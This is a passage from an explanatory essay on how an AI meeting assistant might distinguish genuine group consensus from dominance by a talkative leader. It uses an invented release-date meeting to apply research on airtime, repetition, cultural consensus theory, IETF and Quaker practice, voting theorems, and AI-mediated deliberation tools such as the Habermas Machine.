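| One signal, because Ben always backs Ana | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The 2015 rescue model makes the mistake in the first row. Kim and colleagues say that it treats every utterance as independent and equally good evidence for the plan. They suggest weighting utterances by when people made them, but this wouldn't solve the problem if Ana repeats herself throughout the meeting.

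Counting each person once would be better but still crude. Ana's fifth statement could contain something new, such as the news that Chloe has fixed the bug she was worried about. Repetition can also be informative when different people are working out the details of a plan, which may be why the number of mentions was so useful in the 2018 study. An assistant would need to estimate how much each statement adds to what the speaker, and anyone they tend to echo, has already said.

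Correcting for repetition doesn't help if the list of candidates is incomplete. In the earlier example, F had a probability of 67% because the assistant considered only F, R and D. Suppose it adds a fourth possibility, that the group hasn't settled on anything, and gives all four the same prior. A divided team with a talkative leader could easily have the same conversation as a team that had settled on Friday, so both should have a weight of 4. The weights are now 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the probability of F falls to 40%, the same as the probability that the group hasn't settled on anything.

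Hearing more from Ana wouldn't help the assistant tell these two possibilities apart, because she would probably keep talking in either case. An event that is much more likely in one case than in the other would help, such as Dev offering to package the release. Whether 40% or even 80% is high enough to act on also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Caring more or counting for more

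Even if the assistant knew that the team would ship on Friday, it might still not know whether the others were accommodating Ana because she cared so much or because she had more power. Yang and colleagues' formula, which multiplies each member's priority by how well an action serves them, can also describe how a group makes a choice. The first number then represents a member's influence, and the second represents how strongly they prefer Friday to a delay.

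The table shows two invented versions of the Friday team. A positive preference favours Friday and a negative one favours a delay.

| Member | Influence, team 1 | Preference, team 1 | Influence, team 2 | Preference, team 2 | Influence × preference, both teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | +8 | 0.80 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Ben | 0.20 | +2 | 0.05 | +8 | +0.4 |
| Chloe | 0.20 | −3 | 0.05 | −12 | −0.6 |
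| Dev | 0.20 | −2 | 0.05 | −8 | −0.4 |
| Ed | 0.20 | −1 | 0.05 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.00 | | +0.8 |

Both teams choose Friday, and each member's contribution to the result is the same in both teams. In the first team, everyone has equal influence and Ana cares far more than anyone else. In the second, she has only a mild preference but overrides three people who care more than she does. If everyone in the second team had equal influence, the team would choose the delay.

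The group's choice depends only on each member's influence multiplied by the strength of their preferences. Doubling someone's influence while halving the strength of their preferences therefore leaves the choice unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and an assistant can't solve it just by collecting decisions from more meetings.

What people say gives some further evidence, but it is ambiguous in the same way. Ana may talk a lot because she cares about Friday or because nobody interrupts the team lead. Chloe may object mildly because she doesn't mind much or because she has learned that objecting doesn't work. Measures of who dominates a conversation can describe this pattern but don't by themselves explain it.

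The products may be enough to predict what the team will do under its usual arrangements. To tell whether the team reached a consensus, the assistant needs information about preferences or influence from outside the discussion. Members could privately rate how much each option matters to them, although one might give an 8 where another who cares just as much gives a 5. The team could also state who has the final say. The assistant would then know about Ana's formal authority, but not how strongly Chloe, Dev and Ed object.

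## How could an assistant tell consensus from dominance by a few voices?

Ana spoke more than half the words at a meeting, her plan appeared to win, and nobody was openly objecting by the end. People might call any of these dominance, but an assistant should test for each separately. Someone can talk for most of a meeting and still lose the argument. A quiet manager can settle a question in one sentence, and a bad-tempered one can discourage objections without speaking.

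### Who took the airtime

Airtime is the easiest of these to measure. An assistant that knows who is speaking can add up each person's words and summarise the shares as an effective number of speakers:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where pᵢ is member *i*'s share of the talk. If five people talk equally, N is 5. If one person does all the talking, N is 1. For the Friday meeting,

N = 1 / (0.55² + 0.20² + 0.13² + 0.12² + 0²) = 1 / 0.3738 ≈ 2.7

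The talk was therefore about as concentrated as if 2.7 people had shared it equally.

N doesn't show who talked most or what position they held. If Ana and Chloe had swapped shares, N would still be 2.7, but the person talking most would have been the one who objected to Friday. N also doesn't show how many members were silent. A meeting where three people talk equally and two say nothing has an N of 3, which looks more balanced than the Friday meeting, where only Dev was silent. An assistant should list the silent members separately.

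### Whose view prevailed

An assistant can test for influence by looking at whose proposal the group adopted and who changed position after whom. The apparent outcome, Friday, was Ana's proposal. Only Chloe visibly changed position, moving from an objection to a conditional yes while Ana and Ben both pressed for Friday. Ben agreed with Ana throughout, so the assistant can't tell from the transcript whether she influenced him or he wanted Friday anyway.

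The assistant can also check how much its inference depends on one speaker. It can reread the conversation without that person's turns and see whether it would still conclude that the team had chosen Friday.

| Turns deleted | What is left | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | One supporter of Friday, one remark in favour of R, an objection and a conditional yes | No |
| Ben's | Ana's case for Friday and her closing statement, with the same doubts from others | About as well as before |
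| Chloe's | No objection to Friday | Yes, and it looks stronger |
| Ed's | No mention of the reduced version | Yes, and it looks slightly stronger |
| Dev's | Everything | Unchanged |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on Ana. It also gets stronger when the assistant ignores either of the people who hesitated, which should make the assistant doubt it. If all five people had clearly said yes, ignoring any one of them would have left four supporters and the same conclusion.

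This tests the assistant's reasoning, and only indirectly Ana's effect on her colleagues, because if she had missed the meeting, Dev might have spoken and Chloe might have kept her position. The meaning of the result also depends on how the group makes decisions. If Ana has the final say, the assistant should expect its conclusion to depend on her turns.

### Whether anyone held back

When a few members successfully suppress disagreement, the transcript doesn't show it, so the assistant needs something to compare the transcript with. The best candidate is what members say in private.

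| Member | Public position on Friday at the end | Private ranking of Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | For | First |
| Ben | For | First |
| Ed | None stated | Last |
| Chloe | For, on a condition | Last |
| Dev | None stated | Last |

Nobody publicly opposed Friday when the meeting ended, but three of the five members privately rank it last. That gap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove suppression, because people may be willing to accept an option they rank last. It would be more useful to ask each member privately whether they can accept Friday, and then whether they kept an objection to themselves and why.

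If Dev answers that he kept quiet because Ana snapped at the last person who questioned a deadline, that would be suppression, but not if he answers that he had a headache and doesn't mind much either way. Private answers can mislead too, because Dev may not trust an assistant that sits in the team's channel to keep his answer from Ana.

### One voice repeated

People are fairly bad at separating how often they have heard an opinion from how many people hold it. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) reported six experiments on this in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*. In the first, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners agreed.

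| What the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One statement from one person | 57% |
| Three statements from one person | 66% |
| Three statements from three people | 72% |

Two extra statements from the same man raised the estimate by 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for two extra people, so repetition had about 59% of the effect of additional supporters. Weaver and colleagues give a higher figure, that one person repeating an opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people, because they compare the raw estimates, and a single statement had already produced most of each estimate.

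The result was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people the comments came from, so the students weren't simply confused about who had spoken. In another experiment, students read an emailed opinion either once or in three identical copies, which looked like a quirk of the email software. The extra copies raised students' estimates of support from 38% to 44%.

Weaver and colleagues think a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily, and people mistake this familiarity for popularity. They found some direct evidence for this. Students who had read the repeated comments were quicker to recognise related words, such as "tree", and quicker students gave higher estimates of the opinion's popularity. But familiarity accounted for only a small part of the effect, so other explanations may matter too.

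One of the experiments put people in a position close to an assistant's. Sixty students imagined they were consultants helping the music company Napster hire a chief executive, and read employees' comments in favour of recruiting from outside. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to recommend an outsider averaged 3.45 after one comment and 4.55 after three, whether the three came from one employee or from three different employees. With only about 20 students in each condition, the exact tie is probably luck, but repetition by one employee did make students more willing to recommend an outsider on the group's behalf.

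Knowing the group helps people discount repetition, though perhaps not for long. Repetition made no difference when students judged opinion among Republicans, whose views they already knew, but it had a large effect for an invented Belgian party. In the last experiment, Princeton students judged opinion on their own campus. Repetition didn't affect their judgments if they answered immediately, but it did if they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article.

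The people in these experiments weren't in a meeting, where they could have watched the others' faces or asked questions, so the results are more relevant to someone who reads the notes afterwards. If the notes list three arguments for Friday without saying that Ana made all of them, a colleague who missed the meeting could easily assume that three people supported it. An assistant can reduce this risk by recording who supports each option and counting each person once, which also avoids the inflated odds in the earlier calculation about repeated statements. These experiments don't establish whether language models overcount repeated opinions as people do.

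### Talking and looking like the leader

Talking a lot also makes people look like leaders. Researchers call this the babble hypothesis because, in its strongest form, what the person says doesn't matter. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020) found that speaking time still predicted who emerged as the leader of a small group after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender.

LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes a newer experiment with 198 students in 38 teams. Each team met over Zoom for a simulated climb of Mount Everest, and each member had information the others lacked, such as a weather forecast. The researchers randomly assigned the roles and measured speaking time from the recordings. People who spoke more got higher ratings as leaders, and there was no significant difference between men and women.

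This makes Ana's closing statement harder to interpret. Her colleagues may have accepted it partly because someone who has talked for most of the meeting seems entitled to sum it up. But the students rated leadership, so the experiment doesn't show that talkative members got the decisions they wanted.

Software that detects dominance has the same limitation. In *Modeling Dominance in Group Conversations Using Nonverbal Activity Cues*, Jayagopi, Hung and colleagues (2009) had three people rank the four participants in each of 59 five-minute segments from the AMI meetings by how dominant they seemed. The researchers deliberately didn't define dominance. All three people agreed on who was most dominant in 34 of the segments.

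On those 34 segments, software that chose whoever talked longest was right 85.3% of the time. The best combination of audio measures, which included loudness, number of turns and interruptions, was right 91.2% of the time, a difference of two segments. Software that used only how much people moved was right 76.5% of the time.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The project manager was the most dominant person in 24 of the 34 segments, so a program that always chose the project manager would have been right 71% of the time without analysing the conversation. The comparison is also partly circular, because the software measured how much people talked and about half of the rankers mentioned that as one of their criteria. The cases where the rankers all agreed were also the easy ones. The rankers were less confident about who was least dominant, which suggests that quiet members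 like Dev are harder to judge.

Such a program would almost certainly pick Ana as the dominant person in the Friday meeting. The assistant would learn from this that she seemed dominant to an observer, but not whether Chloe gave way because of her.

### Testing for one shared view

Cultural consensus theory looks for a pattern in people's answers, regardless of how much each person speaks. Anthropologists developed it for cases where they know neither the correct answers about a culture nor which informants are knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both together. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) compares this to working out the answer key for a test while grading the people who took it.

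The simplest version uses true-or-false questions. Person *i* knows the group's shared answer with probability Dᵢ, which the theory calls their competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people give the same answer whenever both know it, and half of the time otherwise:

P(i and j agree) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2

Rearranging this gives a corrected agreement, Cᵢⱼ = 2 × P(i and j agree) − 1, which equals DᵢDⱼ. With three people, there are three such products and three unknown competences, so

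D₁ = √(C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃)

Suppose that, over many questions, Ana and Chloe agree 86% of the time, Ana and Ed 72.5%, and Chloe and Ed 70%. Corrected for chance, these agreement rates become 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The assistant can then estimate each person's competence without knowing the right answers. Ana's is √(0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40) = 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for Chloe and 0.5 for Ed.

For larger groups, *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) describes a calculation that starts with a table of how much each pair of people agrees. It finds the table's first eigenvector, a list of one number per person that reproduces the pattern of agreement as closely as possible. These numbers are the estimated competences, and they serve as weights when averaging answers to find the consensus. If one list reproduces the table well, the answers fit a single shared view. If a second pattern is nearly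 as strong, there may be two camps.

The theory would fail badly on the Friday meeting because it assumes that people's errors are independent, and people in a meeting hear each other's answers. Suppose Ben always copies Ana, so that their corrected agreement is 1, and that each has a corrected agreement of 0.15 with Ed. The formula gives Ana and Ben a competence of √(1 × 0.15 / 0.15) = 1 and gives Ed only 0.15. But Ana's true competence could be 0.3 and Ed's 0.5, since these also multiply to 0.15. The assistant would then mistake dominance for consensus, because it would treat Ana's answers as the team's shared view and Ed as the person who doesn't know it.

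A single meeting also provides too little data. Weller (2007), in *Cultural consensus theory*, recommends at least twenty questions and advises against using only four. The choice between F, R and D is only one question. Even with more questions, some differences in estimated competence may be due to chance, a problem that *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* examines.

The word "competence" is also misleading. It measures how closely someone's answers match the group's, so if Chloe alone knows about a serious bug, her correct answers about the release would lower her score. And if the team has two camps, the smaller one looks poorly informed under a version of the theory that allows only one shared view. Gürkan and Suchow describe versions that allow several. One of their examples is leadership, which some people associate with being authoritative and decisive and others with making decisions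 together. Ana and Chloe could disagree in this way about what a team lead is for.

The theory might work better for finding out how the team makes decisions, because it is meant for questions about shared customs. An assistant could privately ask all five members to mark twenty or more statements as true or false, such as "Ana can set a release date on her own" or "if nobody objects to a summary, we've decided". A strong common pattern would suggest that the team has an unwritten decision rule. Two camps in the answers would mean that members disagree about whether Ana's "so we're agreed" could settle anything. With only five people, the estimates would still be rough.

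### How human chairs judge consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a lot of experience with this problem. It can't easily vote, because it has participants but no formal members, so there is no clear way to decide who is entitled to vote. Instead, the chair of each working group judges when the group has reached "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains how a chair should do this.

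Resnick's central idea is to count unanswered objections instead of people. He imagines a working group in which 100 participants support a protocol and a few object that it will cause network congestion. If nobody responds to the objection, there isn't rough consensus, however many people say the protocol is ready. If the group has seriously considered the objection and has a good reason to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objectors are still unhappy.

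Resnick also considers the reverse case, where most people object. About half a dozen experts agree on a design, except for one who wants a more elegant algorithm, and the others explain why the existing one is safer. The dissenter then recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to demand the new algorithm. When the chair asks whether they have any new information, nobody replies. Resnick thinks the chair may still declare rough consensus for the original design, though he admits this is a very hard call.

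A chair trying to judge consensus is more likely to hear about serious problems by asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" than by asking "Is everyone OK with choice A?", which invites complaints from everybody who prefers something else. The chair can then ask for reasons. Polls are risky near the end of a discussion, because people in the minority may keep quiet once they see how many are against them. When IETF chairs ask a room to hum for or against an option, they are supposed to use the hum to decide where to start the discussion.

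By this standard, Ed's "could live with" is the right kind of answer, but it doesn't show whether he could live with Friday, which is what the team needed to know. Chloe's "fine" is worse evidence of consensus because it could be what Resnick calls capitulation, when participants still think a proposal is deeply problematic but have run out of energy and say, "Forget it, do what you want". Resnick says the chair must still deal with the objection.

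For each objection in a transcript, an assistant can record whether anybody answered it, whether the plan changed, and whether the person who objected responded to the answer. If Ben had told Chloe that the tests now cover the part she was worried about, and she had replied "fine", the case for consensus would be much stronger than if Ana had just repeated that Friday was important.

Judging whether an answer is good enough is harder. Resnick expects the chair to use technical judgement, and lets participants appeal if the chair gets it wrong. His method works best for objections that have a technical answer. If Chloe objects because she promised to be at her son's concert on Friday evening, no test result will settle the matter. Resnick says many IETF groups weren't following the principles in RFC 7282, so the document is evidence of what an experienced participant thinks chairs should do,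 but not of how well his method works.

Resnick took some of his ideas from a book about Quaker decision-making, which is much older than the IETF. Quakers don't vote either. In their business meetings, a clerk listens for the "sense of the meeting" and drafts a minute, which the people present then accept, change or reject. Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs* sets out how this should work. The purpose is religious, since Friends, as Quakers call themselves, are trying to discern God's will, and the guidance explicitly distinguishes this from secular consensus. But several of the practical rules would suit an assistant:

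- The clerk should be wary of giving an opinion. If the clerk is deeply involved in a decision, the meeting should be invited to ask someone else to act as clerk.
- Members shouldn't repeat views they have already expressed.
- The meeting decides whether the minute is right, and accepting it must be a deliberate act.
- Silence "does not necessarily mean consent", so people who disagreed earlier should get time to say whether they can now unite with the minute.

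Ana's meeting broke most of these rules. She argued for Friday and then summarised the result herself, and people left before anyone confirmed her summary. If everyone follows the rule about repetition, it also removes the problem that Weaver and colleagues found.

Quakers have more ways to disagree than Chloe had. According to the reading notes *Michael Sheeran* (2003), a Quaker may abstain, ask to have their opposition recorded in the minutes, or say that they are "unable to unite" with a proposal. A Quaker can also say, "I disagree but do not wish to stand in the way", which counts as endorsing the group's action.

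That last sentence is uncomfortably close to what Chloe said. A Quaker clerk might take it as acceptance, while Resnick's chair might suspect capitulation. I think the difference is mostly in the setting. A Friend who says this knows how the clerk will understand it and knows that stronger objections are available. Nothing suggests that Ana's team has that understanding.

### When one person should count for more

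One objection to all these tests is that unequal talk may be reasonable. Ben may have built the release system, in which case the others should listen to him about whether Friday is feasible. Ana is the team lead, and running the meeting may be her job.

There is good evidence that a person's role can make them talk more. CCL (2025) reported that in the 38 teams on the simulated Everest climb, the formal leaders spoke significantly more than their teammates. Natural talkativeness is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had assigned roles at random. In the AMI meetings, the people who ranked dominance mostly chose the project manager, whose role was to run the meeting, as the most dominant. Jayagopi, Ba and colleagues (2008) estimate status and dominance separately in *Predicting Two Facets of Social Verticality in Meetings*, which seems sensible given these findings.

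It is less clear whether expertise leads people to talk more. Michael Johnson, one of the researchers behind the Everest experiment, told LSU that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence but may better reflect traits such as dominance. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat Ana's 55% as evidence that she is right or that she bullied anyone.

An assistant can learn more from what people do with an expert's contribution. If Ben explains that the server can handle the release and Ed then works out what this means for customers, Ed is using what Ben told him. If everyone drops their objections as soon as Ben speaks, even objections about customers, whom he knows little about, they may be deferring to his status. Neither pattern is conclusive, since people sometimes accept good expert advice without comment.

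Authority can make a decision valid without making it a consensus. If everyone accepts that Ana sets release dates, it is accurate to write in the notes that Ana chose Friday, but not that everyone agreed. Ana would still want to know about Chloe's bug, so it remains worth checking whether people held back.

### What Chloe's "fine" leaves open

Some questions would remain even if the assistant had a perfect transcript and applied every test correctly. For example, Chloe's "fine, if that's what everyone wants" could plausibly mean at least four things.

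| What Chloe may have meant | Has she accepted Friday? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's answer convinced her that the risk is small | Yes | She can explain why the problem no longer worries her |
| She would rather delay but can live with Friday | Yes | She says so privately and plans her work around Friday |
| She is tired of arguing | No | She says privately that her objection still stands |
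| She will go along only if the others really want Friday | No, because they don't | She withdraws her "fine" after hearing from Dev and Ed |

The transcript can make some of these meanings more likely. For instance, the first is hard to believe if nobody answered her objection. But a person who can live with Friday and a person who has given up could say the same words at the same point in the same meeting. Even her hidden ranking wouldn't show which she meant, because someone who puts Friday last could mean any of the four.

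Dev's silence is just as ambiguous, and he left no condition for the assistant to check. Asking him and Chloe privately would help, although Chloe may not know quite what she meant until someone asks.

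## If the group has not agreed, which rule could stand in?

An assistant can find an agreement that the members have already reached, or construct one by applying a rule to their views. The assistant can be wrong about whether the members agreed, such as when its notes say that Chloe accepted Friday and she didn't. A constructed agreement is more like a proposal. The assistant might correctly work out that the reduced version is the best compromise for Ana's team, even though nobody on the team has agreed to it. If the notes say "the team will ship the reduced version", a reader can't tell whether the team agreed to this or the assistant constructed it.

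Some software, such as group recommenders, routinely constructs agreements by turning several people's ratings into one suggestion. According to *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), many group recommenders still do this with rules from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can combine their members' preferences.

### Six rules for one team

Suppose the assistant could see the hidden rankings. Ana and Ben rank the options F, R, D; Ed ranks them R, D, F; and Chloe and Dev rank them D, R, F. With these rankings, the outcome depends on which rule the assistant uses.

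| Rule | Result of applying it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | F 2, D 2, R 1 | F and D tie |
| Run-off between the top two | D 3, F 2, because Ed prefers D to F | D |
| Pairwise majority | R beats F 3–2 and D 3–2 | R |
| Borda count | R 6, D 5, F 4 | R |
| Leader's choice | Ana picks her favourite | F |
| Unanimous consent to any change | Somebody objects to every change | Whatever the team had planned before |

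The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place. Only Ed ranks R first, but R does well because nobody ranks it last.

The rules in the table are all ordinary, and each of the three options wins under at least one. So an assistant that picks a rule for the team has more or less picked the outcome. Tests that give a model a fixed ranking of authority avoid this problem, but Ana's team never stated a rule.

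Even if the assistant knew the rule, it would also need the members' rankings. Suppose the team decides by majority and the choice is between F and R. Ana and Ben clearly prefer F. Ed and Chloe probably prefer R, judging by what they said. That makes it 2–2, so Dev, who didn't speak, has the deciding vote.

### What Arrow's theorem forbids

Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can have every property that people might reasonably want. His theorem is about rankings, whereas the discursive dilemma is about yes-or-no judgements. It applies when at least two people rank at least three options and a rule turns their rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow asked for four things:

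- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group (the Pareto condition).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no member whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).

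No rule can meet all four conditions. For example, suppose Chloe and Dev on the Friday team now decide that a reduced version would be worse than either alternative, because the team would have to do the release work twice. Their ranking becomes D, F, R. Majorities then prefer F to R (4–1), R to D (3–2), and D to F (3–2). These preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the group a ranking.

The Borda count always gives a ranking, possibly with ties, but it breaks the independence condition. With the new rankings, the scores are F 6, D 5 and R 4. The group used to rank R above D and now ranks D above R, even though no member changed how they rank those two.

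By Arrow's theorem, no rule works for every combination of rankings, but a team only needs one that works for the rankings it has. Majority voting works for the Friday team's true rankings, and gives R, then D, then F. It works because the options fit on a line from F through R to D, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and when a group with an odd number of members has them, majority preferences can't form a cycle.

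The theorem also doesn't show that it would be wrong for Ana to decide, because "dictator" is a technical term that would cover even a lead whose colleagues happily let her set every date. Finally, the theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A rule that also uses how strongly people feel can avoid its conclusion, but the assistant must then compare the strength of Ana's feelings with Chloe's.

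### Why people might misreport what they want

All of these calculations assume that people report their preferences honestly. Suppose the team counts first choices and Ana breaks ties. If Ed honestly names R as his first choice, then F and D tie, and Ana picks F, which he likes least. If he names D instead, it wins 3–2 and he gets his second choice.

Adding up the strengths of preferences gives people another reason to misreport them. In the earlier example of a team with equal influence, the preferences for Friday over a delay were +8, +2, −3, −2 and −1. They add up to +4, so the team ships on Friday. If Chloe claims −8 instead of her true −3, the total becomes −1 and the team delays.

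In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for robots that learn what people want by watching them. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot helps one person without knowing exactly what they want. The two share a goal, so the person has good reason to teach the robot accurately. In the version with several principals, each person has private preferences and demonstrates what they want. The robot then tries to maximise their total welfare, while each person tries to maximise only their own.

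The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure doesn't involve chance, allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one person choose, someone's best strategy will sometimes depend on what the others do. In those cases, the procedure rewards people for anticipating the others and adjusting what they show.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world where two people each showed the robot a route. The second person did best by being honest under one pair of preferences, but under another did better by taking a route they wouldn't have chosen for themselves. A computer can find such misleading routes very quickly, so people can't rely on manipulation being too hard to work out.

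Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a later paper with a different subtitle, set out a remedy. The idea is to learn from behaviour that matters to the person doing it. Each person then tries to maximise

β × (what they get from their own demonstration) + (what they get from the robot's later choice)

where β is how much the demonstration matters compared with the robot's choice. Suppose all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M. A misleading demonstration costs the person at least one unit, which counts as β. The most they could gain by influencing the robot is M. So if β is greater than M, lying never pays, whatever rule the robot uses. Smaller values help too. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that someone could profitably misreport fell from a third to a ninth when β rose from 0 to 1.

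The July paper also shows that even when demonstrations are honest, knowing everyone's favourite isn't enough to maximise their total welfare. The first choices of the Friday team, for instance, don't show that four people rank R second. The researchers suggest having people take turns controlling the robot, which carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. This makes people reveal what they would like next.

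The remedy assumes that each person can act separately and will feel the consequences. Talking in a meeting requires very little sacrifice, so β is close to zero there. Chloe also can't demonstrate a delay by herself, because the team has only one release. The assistant could come closest by noticing what people give up for their preferred option, as when Ben offers to spend Thursday night testing.

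The assistant could use a simpler rule for Ana's team. If the members' preferences are single-peaked, it can ask each member for their favourite and pick the middle one on the line. The favourites are F, F, R, D and D, so the middle one is R. Ana can't pull the result towards F by exaggerating, because she is already at that end, and Chloe can't pull it towards D. Fickinger and colleagues mention single-peaked preferences as a known way around Gibbard's theorem, but reject this approach for their robots because preferences in real tasks are often more complicated. The rule would also fail for Ana's team if Chloe and Dev really ranked the reduced version last.

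### Writing a statement that people can accept

The rules so far choose among options already suggested, but a language model can also write new options. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to do this for small groups in the UK. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model wrote 16 possible consensus statements, and a second model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement. The system combined these predictions into a group score for each statement and chose the one that scored highest.

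The formula for the score has a setting, α, for how much inequality matters:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement. At α = 0, the score is the average. At α = 1, where the formula needs a separate definition, it is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* values. As α grows towards infinity, the score approaches the least satisfied person's predicted agreement. Suppose four people rate statement A at 7 and one rates it at 1, while all five rate statement B at 5.

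| Setting | Statement A | Statement B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (average) | 5.8 | 5.0 | A |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | 4.7 | 5.0 | B |
| α = ∞ (least satisfied person) | 1.0 | 5.0 | B |

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the settings when people rated the results, though the choice of setting should matter a lot in principle. This may be because a well-written statement can often please both most people and the strongest dissenter, which is harder to do with a release date.

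With α at 0, participants preferred the model's statements to those of untrained or lightly prompted models more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On questions that had divided the group, about 41% of rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

In one test, the researchers secretly left out the opinions of one or two of the five members when generating a statement. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, though they rated its quality about the same. So the model was using the specific opinions it received, and people it hadn't heard from were more likely to dissent. An assistant that drafted a compromise from the Friday transcript would leave Dev out in the same way.

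Bakker and colleagues also warn that people may treat good writing as a reason to agree, which could give more confident or authoritative members extra influence. Someone could also present a consensus statement as unanimous when it isn't, and use it to justify actions the group hasn't approved.

### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind then built the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it:

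1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. The system writes 16 statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and picks a winner in a simulated election. It repeats this to get several winners.
3. The people themselves rank these statements, and the system finds the overall winner.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and people rank those too.

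Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs. An option that beats all the others wins. If no option does, the method uses chains of pairwise victories to choose the winner. It would choose R for the Friday team. It also stops several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model writes all the candidates.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, a member of each group acted as mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. That lead is modest, the mediators weren't professionals, and this experiment didn't include the critiques. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time.

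People's own views moved closer together as well. The gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

Views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements didn't ignore minorities. The researchers used a language model to place each text on a scale between the two sides, then estimated each side's weight in the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have helped them. A silent member like Dev would probably benefit most from the private opinions and critiques, since he could take part without interrupting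 Ana.

Critics mostly object to the idea of deliberation built into the machine. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine treats agreement as necessary, so a group can't end by concluding that its differences are irreconcilable. Participants also never argue with each other, and the machine takes their preferences as given when they should be forming them together. The last point is only partly fair, because many participants did change their views, though without having to defend them to anyone. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics and argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

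Tessler and colleagues respond to the worry about agreement by saying that a statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". This is reasonable for a citizens' assembly, but it limits how an assistant could use the statement. All five members of Ana's team could endorse "we want a reliable release soon, and some of us doubt that Friday is realistic", and the assistant still wouldn't know whether to release anything.

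The machine may also work differently in hierarchical groups. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI relayed the junior's views, juniors took part more but felt less satisfied and less safe. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. When the AI made its own counterarguments instead, juniors were more satisfied. Private opinions might therefore help Dev speak up, but Ana might still discount them.

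In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that the Schulze voting method lets a slim majority override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The minority weights that Tessler and colleagues measured are averages, so they don't rule this out in any particular group.

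Chooi and colleagues suggest the proportional veto core, which gives every group of members a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if

share of options that they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the members

Chloe, Dev and Ed are 60% of the team, so they can block any option if they all prefer more than 40% of the options to it. All three prefer two thirds of the options to F, so they can block F. Ana and Ben are 40% of the team, so they need more than 60%. Both prefer two thirds of the options to D, which is just enough to block D. Nobody can block R. One person alone would need more than 80%, so Chloe couldn't stop the release by herself, even if only she knew about a serious bug.

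In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that a fair election will still give an unfair result if the model's predictions are wrong for people who struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also warn that in much larger groups, aiming for endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

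Some later systems change the goal or reduce the work people have to do. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds a statement piece by piece to suit the least satisfied person. It also argues that earlier methods let the language model shape which statements are possible. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading and replying take time. A representative could speak for Dev at every meeting, but the assistant would then be inferring the team's intent from the representative's inference about what Dev wants.

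### Several statements instead of one

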